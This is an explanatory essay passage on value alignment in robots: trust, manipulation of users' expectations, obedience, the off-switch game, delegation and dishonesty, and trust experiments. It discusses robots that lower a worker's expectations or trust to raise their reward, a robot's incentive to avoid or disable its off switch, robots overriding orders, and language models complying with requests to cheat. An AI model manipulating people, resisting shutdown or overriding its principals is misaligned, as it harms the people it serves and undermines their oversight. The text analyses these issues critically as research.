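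The paper is a proposal that includes a small pilot study. Students took turns steering a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, around obstacles by remote control while others watched. The researchers told each operator to drive either competently or incompetently, but didn't define the terms or tell the observers which instruction the operator had received. The correlation between instructed and perceived competence was 0.69 for observers and 0.78 for operators. The higher figure for operators is unsurprising because they knew their instructions.

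The observers' figure shows that the way a robot moves affects how competent people think it is. It doesn't show that anyone's values came closer to a robot's, because the researchers didn't measure anyone's values and a person made the robot's decisions. The observers were also mostly right, since they thought less of the robot when someone was driving it badly. The pilot did not include the different case of a robot that chooses its actions to change people's opinions of it.

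### The same means for good and ill

Tsoi and colleagues raise the main objection to their own framework. A robot that can improve a person's state of mind can use the same means to manipulate her. They call this influential inseparability.

The robot's two-part reward combines a task component with the worker's satisfaction. Suppose satisfaction is the number of crates the robot delivers per hour minus the number the worker expects. The robot can then gain a point either by delivering one more crate or by leading her to expect one fewer. The task component rewards only the extra crate, but if the motors are already at their limit, the robot can increase its reward only by lowering her expectations.

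Measures of value alignment also don't show which side changed. Suppose a worker gives avoiding strain a weight of 2 and the robot gives it a weight of 1. The weights can come to match because the robot learns to wait, or because months of hurried handovers lead the worker to settle for 1. The match is equally good in both cases, but only the robot's change helps protect her back.

Tsoi and colleagues reply that robots influence people anyway, and that leaving this influence out of the model is more dangerous. They are right that engineers can't limit an influence the system doesn't represent. A robot that learns from satisfaction ratings could discover flattery by trial and error, without any explicit model of the person. But their proposal both represents the influence and rewards the robot for it. A robot whose reward leaves out satisfaction still affects the worker's trust, but gains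 nothing directly by raising it.

The paper names two possible safeguards, which the researchers have not yet built or tested. One is a limit on how fast the robot may change a person's trust. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 100 and the limit is 2 points per shift. A manipulative robot could still raise a worker's trust by 40 points in 20 shifts, and she would be less likely to notice than if it happened in an afternoon. The limit could also block changes that should happen. If the gripper develops a fault overnight, her trust should fall sharply before the first crate. Engineers could apply the limit only to increases, which would allow such drops but would not prevent gradual manipulation. Either way, the limit applies to the robot's estimate of her trust, which may be wrong.

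The other safeguard is a regulariser for autonomy, a term in the formula that penalises the robot for reducing a person's independence. This needs a measure of independence. Counting how often the worker overrules the robot doesn't work, because the count would be zero whether she agrees with everything it does or it has talked her into everything. A penalty can also be outweighed, like the weight on strain and unlike the rule about shoulder height, so the robot will still manipulate her if doing so brings enough satisfaction.

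A better check might be whether the robot's influence makes the worker's beliefs more accurate. An auditor could ask her to estimate the robot's weights with sliders, as in the scout game, or to guess how often it drops a crate, and compare her answers with the facts. If her trust rises while her guesses get worse, something is wrong. Someone other than the robot would have to ask, or the robot would be assessing itself. The check also has gaps. A robot can mislead people by showing them only its best handovers, and accurate beliefs about the robot would not reveal whether it had changed the worker's own values.

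For the handover robot, the simplest precaution is probably to leave satisfaction out of the reward and let people read the ratings. The robot would then slow down for a flinching worker only if its engineers had programmed it to, which seems a small loss. The loss is larger with a rehabilitation robot, because a patient who gives up on the exercises won't recover. Telling him that he lifted his arm higher than last week may get him through another set, and a good physiotherapist would say the same if it were true.

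## What is required of a robot that acts on someone's behalf

The handover robot works beside the worker, so she can see what it does with every crate. Suppose the company also gives her a cart robot that she can send to the loading bay for eight more crates. While she keeps stacking, the robot decides which crates to take and whether to cut in front of a colleague waiting for the lift. Her colleagues will treat these decisions as hers. If the robot cuts in, she may not find out until the colleague complains to her.

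A robot that acts on someone's behalf makes choices that count as that person's, often where the person can't see them. One way to find out what this requires of the robot is to leave out a possible requirement and see what goes wrong.

If a robot fetching eight crates from a loading bay doesn't know the values of the worker it is helping, it may bring the heaviest ones because they were nearest the door. A robot handing her the crates could make a similar mistake, but she would notice at the first crate and push the arm away. She isn't at the loading bay to refuse a crate, so a robot that learns from her reactions gets less evidence there. It needs a decent estimate of her values before it leaves, or a way to ask her.

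A robot that has learned its client's values must also act on them, rather than on the weights its makers or owners installed. In the search game, Bhat and Shi tested what they called a non-adaptive learner. It learned each player's weights and used them to predict whether the player would take its advice, but it still recommended whatever scored best under its own weights. That is tolerable in an adviser, because the player can refuse. A delegate that worked this way could be worse than one that had not learned its client's values, because it could also predict which of its choices the client would object to.

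A robot that prioritizes a good estimate of the values of the person it acts for will still sometimes be wrong, so that person has to be able to correct it. It is less obvious that the robot should do everything the person says.

### When to follow an order

A self-driving car should give control to an owner who takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) use these cases in *Should Robots be Obedient?* to introduce a mathematical model of obedience, which they studied with proofs and simulations but no human participants.

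At each step, a human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, only the human knows the weights behind their common reward, and here the robot can learn them from her orders. The robot's autonomy advantage is the extra reward it can expect compared with following every order:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{robot's choice}) - R(\text{order})\right]$$

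The noisily rational worker in the earlier example picks the better, slow handover about 73% of the time. The other 27% of her orders are mistakes, and an obedient robot loses a point on each. A robot that has learned her weight ignores the mistakes, so its $\Delta$ is 0.27 points per crate.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on the average of its updated beliefs about the weights in the human's preferences can expect to do at least as well as an obedient one. Complete obedience is the best policy only if the human never gives a wrong order. In the simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. Its advantage over an obedient robot was eventually larger with erratic people, though it took longer to learn what they wanted.

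This all assumes that the robot's model of the person includes everything she cares about. A forklift might be backing up behind the worker when she orders the fast handover so that she can get out of the way. If the robot's reward function contains only time and strain, the robot will treat the order as one of her usual mistakes and lower the crate slowly while the forklift gets closer, whereas an obedient robot would hand it over at once.

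In the simulations, robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often, and their $\Delta$ could become negative. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Engineers who are unsure whether forklifts matter should therefore probably include them as a feature.

A robot can sometimes detect that its list of features is too short. If the worker orders a handover that takes 12 seconds and causes 4 points of strain when one that takes 9 seconds and causes 2 is available, no positive weight on strain can explain her choice. Either she made a mistake or she cares about something else, such as a puddle. Milli and colleagues designed a robot that obeys every order during a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks how many of those orders, taken one at a time, its model can explain.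 Unless it can explain nearly all of them, it goes on obeying. This robot did better than the original version when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right for the handover robot. The cart robot has a further problem, because it mostly acts without orders at the loading bay.

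### Why a robot might accept being stopped

The client could ask the robot to show her its plan and give her a chance to stop it. But a robot that maximises a fixed reward function has a reason to avoid being stopped, because it can't earn more reward once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how uncertainty about the client's values can give the robot a reason to let her stop it.

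In their game, the robot has a plan and moves first. It can switch itself off, carry out the plan without giving the human a chance to intervene, or announce the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot is trying to do what is most valuable to her, but only she knows what the plan is worth to her. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the cart robot plans to clear space by moving a stack of crates that a colleague has left in the bay. It estimates a 70% chance that this is worth 4 points to the worker and a 30% chance that it is worth −5, perhaps because the colleague has just sorted the crates. Acting at once is worth $0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 5 = 1.3$ points on average. If the robot waits for the worker to decide and she always decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth $0.7 \times 4 = 2.8$ points on average. She therefore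 prevents an expected loss of 1.5 points.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. Waiting helps because the human's decision depends on what the plan is worth. The robot would gain nothing by exposing itself to a lightning strike, which could also switch it off but would provide no information about her values.

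People make mistakes, however. The table shows how many the robot can tolerate if the person is as likely to reject a good plan as to approve a bad one.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she makes no mistakes | Waiting is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 95% | 3.55 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | never better |

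A robot that is certain about a person's values does better to bypass her if there is any chance that she will stop a good plan. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version in which the person first communicates her preferences. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. But uncertainty doesn't always justify deferring to a person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

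A robot that is as uncertain as possible about the human's values can't tell which plan to propose, so engineers can't solve the problem by maximizing its uncertainty. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more options to choose from. The game covers only one decision, and the human's response is the robot's only source of information about her values. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it could, and then decide.

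The argument gets weaker as the robot learns. After a year of fetching crates, the cart robot may be 99% sure of most plans, so even a few mistakes by its client would make waiting the worse option. The stop button on a machine that can crush someone's foot should therefore cut power to the motors whatever the robot calculates. The game is more useful for deciding which plans the robot should show its client before acting.

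### What instructions leave out

The worker who sends the robot for eight crates doesn't mention the lift, and people leave similar gaps when they hire each other. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot's reward function with a contract. A complete contract would specify what the hired person receives for every action in every circumstance. But nobody can foresee every circumstance, writing more terms costs money, and a court can't check everything that matters. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover hurricanes or rotten peas.

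Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Designers can't think of everything, engineering is expensive, and nobody yet knows how to make a machine learn some of the things people value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable. They acknowledge that a hired person has interests of her own, whereas a robot's goal comes from its designer. But a robot pursues the reward function it was given, so there can be a conflict of interest wherever that function differs from what people want.

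Economists also warn against rewarding only the measurable part of a job. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, encourages them to neglect whatever the tests don't cover, so a fixed salary may be better. In the warehouse, the robot can measure time to a fraction of a second, but it has to estimate strain from a camera image of a worker in a winter jacket. Rewarding speed less may protect the worker's back better than timing each crate more precisely.

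To show how people handle the remaining gaps, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier research. A robot gets a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't include vases. A person paid by the box, under a contract that doesn't cover vases either, walks round the vase. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

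A rule to disturb as little as possible would not solve this. If the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that robots learn to predict what the surrounding community would judge wrong and count it as a loss. These norms belong to a group, so learning them differs from learning a client's preferences.

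A robot that acts on someone's behalf needs limits that it owes to third parties. A worker may not care at all how long her colleague waits for the lift. If so, a robot that knows her values perfectly and gives them priority will cut in front of the colleague every time. The limit therefore has to come from something other than her values.

Community norms are a reasonable guide for a robot, but they can be unfair. If everyone on the night shift thinks agency staff should wait until last, a robot that predicts the shift's disapproval will learn to make them wait. Law and written rules still have to protect people whom the group ignores.

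A robot that refuses an instruction doesn't always have to abandon the job. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a scenario in which a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate above its rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse and express concern about safety, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. Offering the dolly seems best for a robot acting on the supervisor's behalf, because the crate still gets moved without anyone having to stand near an overloaded arm.

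### A patient, a therapist and a clinic

A robot's duties are harder to define when several people have a claim to be its client. The University of Michigan notes that some rehabilitation patients accept more pain to recover quickly, while others prefer a slower, less painful recovery. A therapist may also have set a treatment plan, and the clinic may want to keep sessions short.

Suppose the robot can offer three sessions, and the patient's score for each is its expected progress minus his weight on pain times the pain. His weight is 1. The clinic has also told the robot, but not the patient, to deduct 0.1 points for every minute over 30. (All the numbers are invented.)

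| Session | Pain | Progress | Minutes | Patient's score | Score after the clinic's deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 3 | 4 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate, with rests | 5 | 8 | 45 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Hard | 7 | 9 | 30 | 2 | 2 |

The moderate session is best for the patient, but the robot chooses the hard one because of the schedule. The patient suffers two extra points of pain and probably assumes that the robot chose the session to help him recover. He has a stop button, but no reason to think he should press it now. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is the capacity to get one's choice carried out in practice. Unless the robot discloses the conflict between the schedule and his interests, the patient has only formal authority.

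If the clinic really has only 30 minutes, the robot should tell him so and let him choose between the gentle and hard sessions. He would still choose the hard one, which scores 2 against the gentle one's 1, but he would know that a longer appointment would have hurt less, and he could ask for one next time.

The therapist's plan has a different kind of authority because it may reflect facts about the patient's body that he doesn't know. A patient in a hurry who gives pain a weight of 0.25 would score the hard session at 7.25 and the moderate one at 6.75. But if the therapist has ruled out hard sessions until a tendon heals, the robot should remove that option, since the patient's willingness to bear pain doesn't strengthen the tendon.

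A patient with a weight of 3 would choose the gentle session even if the plan called for the moderate one. The robot can tell him that he will make half as much progress, and it can call the therapist. It shouldn't push his arm further than he has agreed to, because he is the one who feels the pain.

Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, discuss a similar conflict for a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot should base its decisions on the user's values and also follow the doctor's care plan. They say the robot should be able to reason about whose values take priority and explain its choice, but they leave open whether health comes before free will. They also hold that robots are artefacts and that responsibility stays with people. When a robot can't settle a question, it should pass the decision to a person, with enough information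 to explain why.

Disclosing whom a robot acts for may also affect how others treat it. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,198 people. Participants treated a machine partner with substantially more consideration when they knew that a human would receive its earnings. The worker's colleagues might similarly be more willing to let the cart robot use the lift first if they knew whose crates it was fetching.

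### How delegating changes the client

Even when a robot meets all these requirements, what it does still depends on what its client asks for, and people may ask a machine to do things they wouldn't do themselves. Two sets of experiments seem to give opposite results.

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, studied social dilemmas, in which each person's interests conflict with the group's. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), 1,225 volunteers took part in computerised experiments about autonomous vehicles. Participants decided whether to turn off a car's air conditioning, giving up comfort to save energy. Some decided as if they were driving, and others programmed the car in advance.

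The programmers were significantly more likely to turn it off, whether or not they considered themselves selfish, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* Follow-up experiments suggested that programming made the immediate, selfish reward less prominent in people's minds. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the effect also appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars. The researchers were surprised, because earlier work on human intermediaries had led them to expect more selfishness.

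In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, 150 pairs of people drove robotic vehicles remotely, and automatic braking made them more likely to give way. The drivers still made most of the decisions, so the experiment tested assistance rather than full delegation.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments using software, not robots. In the basic task, participants privately watched ten die rolls and were paid one US cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a program in one of three ways.

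| How participants reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them themselves | about 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each of the six possible results | about 75% |
| Chose one of three example datasets to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers directly, without sorting people into honest and dishonest.

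Another 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of such requests across this task and one about tax evasion, even though refusing cost them money. Newer models have replaced these four and may behave differently. The most effective warning the researchers tried was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness worked less well.

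Both sets of results can be true because the temptations were different. Air conditioning offers immediate comfort, which is less tempting to someone who is planning ahead. The money from the die rolls was just as attractive to people who delegated as to those who didn't. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people hold back there because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and a dial lets them profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one.

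The clarity of the instructions probably matters too, since someone who programs a car to leave the air conditioning on can't pretend not to know what it will do. But it can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell from 95% to 75% among people who had to spell out every false report, a drop Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

Both effects could influence a manager who sets the handover robot's pace. If he chooses how much weight the robot gives to strain a week in advance, he isn't deciding during the 4:50 rush and may be more considerate. But if the control is a dial that runs from "careful" to "fast", he can turn it up without thinking about anyone's back. The company could instead make him enter how many extra seconds the robot should take to spare the worker one point of strain, and show the worker that number.

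## Whether matching values increase trust and improve joint work

Researchers who teach robots people's values usually expect people to trust such robots more and work better with them. The expectation of greater trust comes from research on technologies that most people can't check. For example, someone who lives near a nuclear power station can't inspect its cooling system, so she has to decide whether to rely on the people who run it.

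In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) proposed that people trust those who seem to share their salient values, meaning the values that matter for the decision at hand. A resident who puts safety far above cost would trust a plant manager who seems to do the same. They surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener, and the answers fitted a model in which shared values lead to trust, and trust leads people to see more benefit and less risk in a technology.

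Survey results can fit such a chain without showing which step causes which. Someone who already likes nuclear power may trust the people who run it and then assume that they share her values. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006), in *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality*, list value similarity as one of at least three approaches to trust. Another, the dimensional approach, divides trust into components, much as Mayer, Davis and Schoorman did with ability, benevolence and integrity. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, acknowledged that most studies in the field are surveys, which reveal little about causes, and called for more experiments. Experiments are easier with machines, because a researcher can set a machine's values and measure the effect on trust.

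### Five agents and a hostage

In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) tested whether people put more trust in agents whose values are similar to their own. The 89 participants imagined rescuing a hostage from a building, with advice from five agents in turn. The agents were software, not robots, and sent scripted messages in a chat window.

Before the task, each participant filled in a questionnaire that ranked ten values from Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and hedonism. One agent then promoted the participant's top two values, the next promoted her third and fourth, and so on. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, so they differed only in the advice that followed. For example, an agent that promoted security and self-direction told the participant to hand the kidnapper over to the police, but let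 her choose the equipment.

After each message, participants rated how similar the agent's values were to their own and how much they trusted it. The rank correlation between the two ratings was 0.46. If there were no ties, the agent rated as more similar was also trusted more in 73% of pairs of ratings. When participants chose one agent to take into the building, more than 72% picked the one they had ranked highest on both similarity and trust.

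Participants rated the agents built around their top two values as less similar to themselves than the agents built around their third and fourth values or their fifth and sixth. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore set aside the intended order and analysed only the ratings. This meant they could not test whether similarity they had created produced trust. They could only correlate ratings of similarity and trust that the same person gave about the same message, one straight after the other. A clearly worded or sensible message could have raised both. Of the 55 people who explained their choice of agent, 42% mentioned common values, but 23% mentioned balanced advice.

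The researchers suspect that the scenario partly explains the result. Self-direction and universalism may matter a lot in a student's life but have little to do with rescuing a hostage, where security is obviously important. That would fit the original theory, which was about salient values rather than a person's values in general. The researchers also suggest that some participants read different values into the messages than the writers had intended. The first explanation implies that a worker's general outlook on life is a poor guide to what would make her trust the handover robot. The weight the robot gives to strain is more likely to matter.

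### Two experiments with opposite results

In two experiments, Bhat and colleagues at the University of Michigan varied the advising robot's weights. Students played the search game described earlier, in which a robot advises the player whether to send an armoured robot into each building first. Each student played three missions of 40 sites, with a different advising robot for each mission. The first robot kept its own weights and assumed that the player shared them. The second, the non-adaptive learner, learned the player's weights but still advised according to its own. The third adopted the weights it had learned. The researchers varied the order of the missions, and players rated their trust after every site.

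The first experiment, with 30 students, started the learning from an informed prior based on earlier players. The second, with 24 students, started from a uniform prior, which treats all weights as equally likely.

| Prior | Measure | Robot that didn't learn | Robot that learned but didn't adapt | Robot that adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
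| Informed | Advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Informed | Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Informed | Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Uniform | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Uniform | Advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Uniform | Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Uniform | Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

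Adapting to a player's values clearly increased trust when the robot started from a uniform prior. Players also reported less frustration and a lower workload with the robot that adapted. The second robot, which learned a player's values but did not act on them, had almost no benefit from learning them.

With the informed prior, trust was about the same for all three robots. The only significant difference was that players intended to rely less on the robot that adapted than on the one that didn't learn. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adapting robot's small adjustments made it less predictable. That is possible, but players still followed both robots' advice equally often during the mission.

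Average trust in the robot that didn't learn fell from 0.73 in the first experiment to 0.42 in the second, though the robot was supposedly the same in both. The two groups of students were different, but the more likely reason is that the robot's own weights had changed. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, an early report on 12 students, that the uniform prior also set the weights of the robots that didn't adapt. That prior has an average of 0.5, which gives health and time equal weight, and a longer 2024 chapter by Bhat and colleagues uses the same weight for the non-adapting robot in a simulation. The researchers don't give the non-adapting robots' weights for the first experiment, but they attribute its result to the informed prior, which they say left little room for improving the match. This explanation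 makes sense only if the non-adapting robots also had weights close to the players'.

A weight of 0.5 has drastic consequences in the simulation. There, meeting a gunman without the armoured robot costs 10 units of health, and deploying the armoured robot costs 10 units of time. If $w$ is the weight on health and $p$ is the chance of a gunman, deploying it is worthwhile only when

$$10\,w\,p > 10\,(1-w), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{1-w}{w}$$

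For a player with $w = 0.8$, protection scores better whenever the chance of a gunman is above 25%. For a robot with $w = 0.5$, that chance would have to be above 100%, so sending the player in unprotected always scores better at that site. If the costs in the students' game were similar, the robot kept giving advice that must have looked reckless to anyone who cared about health.

On this reading, the two experiments are consistent, because players trusted robots whose weights were close to their own, whether a robot had learned those weights during the mission or started with them. A good estimate of what workers want might therefore be as useful to a company buying a handover robot as a robot that learns. But the Michigan students were much alike, so an average suited most of them. An average may suit hardly anyone on a warehouse shift that includes both 20-year-olds and people with bad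 backs.

This is better evidence of cause than the chat experiment, because the researchers decided which robot adapted. It still doesn't show that players trusted the robot because it seemed to share their values, since the questionnaires didn't ask about that. A player told to walk unprotected into a house where a gunman is probably waiting might conclude that the robot values speed above her health, or that it is broken. Either conclusion would lower her overall trust rating, though the first is about the robot's intentions and the second is about its competence.

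### What happened to the work

Matching values did not significantly improve the team's performance in either experiment. Scores were 5.7 points higher with the robot that adapted than with the one that didn't learn when the prior was uniform, and 5.6 points lower when the prior was informed. Individual scores varied so widely that chance could explain both differences. An experiment with 24 or 30 players could easily miss a real gain of that size, so these results don't rule out that matching values helps joint work.

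The 2024 chapter offers a good explanation for the lack of a clear gain. Players saw the drone's estimate of the danger and the time a search would take, which was usually enough for them to decide on their own, so they made much the same choices whatever the robot recommended. The adapting robot's advice matched those choices more often, and Bhat and colleagues suspect that this agreement raised trust and reduced workload.

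In many cases the robot was probably recommending what players would have done anyway, so the rise from 28 to 36 sites doesn't mean that they let it guide them at eight more. An adviser like that is pleasant to work with and may spare someone the effort of arguing with a machine, but it can't add much to the result. The handover robot can add more, because it does half the work itself. If it waits until the worker has turned round, that is better for her back even if she would have made the same choice.

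### A formula for trust

Before the robot in these experiments gave advice, it estimated how the advice would affect the player's trust. Its model treats trust as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each success adds $v^s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds $v^f$ to $\beta$. The expected level of trust is

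$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

The starting values and the two step sizes vary from person to person. For example, a player who starts with $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 4$ has a trust of 0.60. If a failure counts twice as much for her as a success ($v^s = 1$ and $v^f = 2$), one success raises her trust to 7/11, or about 0.64, while one failure lowers it to 6/12, or 0.50. After 20 successes in a row, her trust would be 0.87, and a failure would then lower it by only about 0.05, because each event matters less as the record grows. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time, her trust eventually settles at around two thirds.

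Whether the robot's advice succeeds depends on the player's values. It succeeds if following it turns out at least as well, scored with her own weights, as doing the opposite would have. Suppose the robot advises her to go in without protection, and a gunman inside shoots her. With $w = 0.8$, she loses 8 points and would have lost 2 by using the armoured robot, so the advice fails. With $w = 0.3$, she loses 3 points and would have lost 7, so the same advice succeeds.

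The model has no separate term for whether the player thinks the robot shares her values. In the model, a mismatch reduces trust only by producing advice that turns out badly for her.

### Why alignment matters more when there is danger

Bhat and colleagues used this model to simulate players with different weights in towns with different levels of danger. When the danger was high, trust was much lower if the player's and the robot's weights didn't match, but when the danger was low, trust stayed high even with a poor match.

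The formula shows why. A cautious player with $w = 0.8$ and a robot that always sends her in unprotected have very different values, but the robot's advice fails only when there is a gunman inside. If 30% of the sites have gunmen, the advice succeeds at the other 70%, and her trust settles near 0.7, assuming successes and failures affect it equally. If 70% of the sites have gunmen, it settles near 0.3. Similarly, a worker might trust a careless handover robot for months if every box is light, then lose that trust within days when heavy crates arrive.

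A perfect match in values can also produce low trust. Suppose the player and the robot both give health a weight of 0.95, and the chance of a gunman at the next site is 10%. Going in unprotected has an expected loss of $0.95 \times 10 \times 0.1 = 0.95$, while using the armoured robot has a loss of $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, so the robot correctly recommends protection. But nine out of ten such sites have no gunman. At those sites, the player loses time for nothing, and the model counts the advice as a failure.

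Real people may be more forgiving when a precaution turns out to be unnecessary, just as homeowners don't usually stop trusting their insurer because they haven't had a fire. However, the screen on which the students rated their trust also showed whether the building had contained a threat, which gave them some encouragement to judge by results. The experiment with the uniform prior is consistent with the simulation at one level of danger. Gunmen were present at 23 of the 40 sites, and the robot that adapted gained more trust. The claim that a mismatch does little damage when risks are low is based on the simulation.

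### Robots that announce their intentions

Players of the search game had to infer the robot's values from its advice. A robot could instead announce its intentions, or its manufacturer could describe them. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 participants watched a video of a security robot checking three visitors' credentials. It let in anyone it could verify and told anyone else to go back to the checkpoint. It also used a nonlethal weapon on one of the visitors, an actor working with the researchers. Different participants received different information about the robot's reliability and social intent.

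The robot's reliability affected both how trustworthy participants found it and their trust itself, meaning their willingness to be vulnerable to it. Its stated intent affected how trustworthy they found it. According to the review *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, people rated a robot's benevolence and integrity higher when its stated intent was to sacrifice itself than when it was something else. This suggests that stating a robot's intent can improve people's opinion of its intentions, but that good intentions don't make up for unreliability. For example, a worker may accept that a handover robot is meant to protect her back but still keep her hands away from it if its gripper slips.

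In a follow-up study, *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) recruited 340 people online and also varied how much authority the robot had to decide for itself. Participants trusted the robot more when the researchers described its intent as benevolent rather than self-protective. Intent seemed to matter most when the robot had discretion over whether to act on it. That makes sense, because if engineers have fixed every movement in advance, a person can't use the robot's stated concern for her back to predict what it will do next.

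Announcements don't always work, however. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) reports that people were more willing to help a robot that stated its limitations, but that stating its intentions had no such effect. Helping a robot is different from trusting it, so this doesn't contradict the security studies, but it is a reason not to expect too much from a robot's stated intentions.

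A company could also easily have the handover robot say "Your safety comes first" while setting its weight on strain to zero. For the first few crates, the worker might trust it as much as she would trust a robot that did give weight to her strain. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* mentions an argument that when people credit automation with benevolence, they are really judging its designer. If so, the workers most likely to believe the statement are those who already trust the company.

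### From the screen to the warehouse floor

These participants read messages, played a game or judged a robot from a video or a description, so none of them risked physical injury. *Botson* (2026), which presents a low-cost platform for research on social robots, describes evidence that a robot's body affects trust. In one experiment, people preferred playing rock-paper-scissors with Pepper, a humanoid robot, to playing with an AI that had no body, and said they found Pepper more engaging and were less suspicious of it. A trust rating of 0.65 in a video game therefore can't predict how much people would trust a robot standing beside them.

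The direction of the effect may carry over better than its size. Bhat and colleagues cite research on autonomous vehicles in which people had more trust in cars that kept adapting their driving style to users' changing preferences. But a physical robot can also gain trust by showing competence, which requires no agreement about values. They also describe an experiment by Chen and others in which a robot arm shared a pick-and-place task with a person. The arm began with easy objects to build trust and moved on to harder ones once trust was high, so that people would interrupt less.

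A direct test of the theory would have workers take real crates from two robots that have the same gripper and drop loads equally often, but give different priority to limiting strain. Workers would rate each robot's competence, intentions and values separately. If they trusted the intentions of the robot with more closely matching values more, but trusted both robots' competence equally, that would be much better evidence than a single rating on a slider.

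### When agreement does harm

The performance score in the Michigan experiments combined the player's remaining health and time at the end of a mission, using weights the player had stated beforehand. A player who gave health 80% of the weight and finished with 60% of her health and 30% of her time would score $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 30 = 54$. Every player's priorities therefore count as correct, so the score can't be used to tell whether a robot harmed the mission by adopting bad ones.

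Bhat and colleagues themselves point out that a person's values may not be the best ones for the team's task. Suppose a player is so afraid of gunmen that she wants the armoured robot at all 40 sites. Each deployment takes about 15 seconds, so if the robot agreed with her every time, she would spend about 10 of the mission's 25 minutes waiting for it.

They suggest looking for a middle ground between full alignment and none, but averaging two weights doesn't necessarily produce behaviour halfway between the two. Suppose the warehouse worker gives strain a weight of 0.5 and an occupational therapist recommends 2. The average is 1.25, but for an ordinary crate the robot chooses the slow handover only if the weight is above 1.5. It would keep hurrying as she wants, and the compromise would do nothing for her back.

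It would be better to find out why she chose 0.5. She may believe that a sore back always recovers overnight, a factual mistake that someone can correct before the robot copies it. Or she may know the risks and need the bonus for moving more crates. In that case, her priorities aren't obviously mistaken, and changing the bonus would probably help her more than a robot that overrules her.

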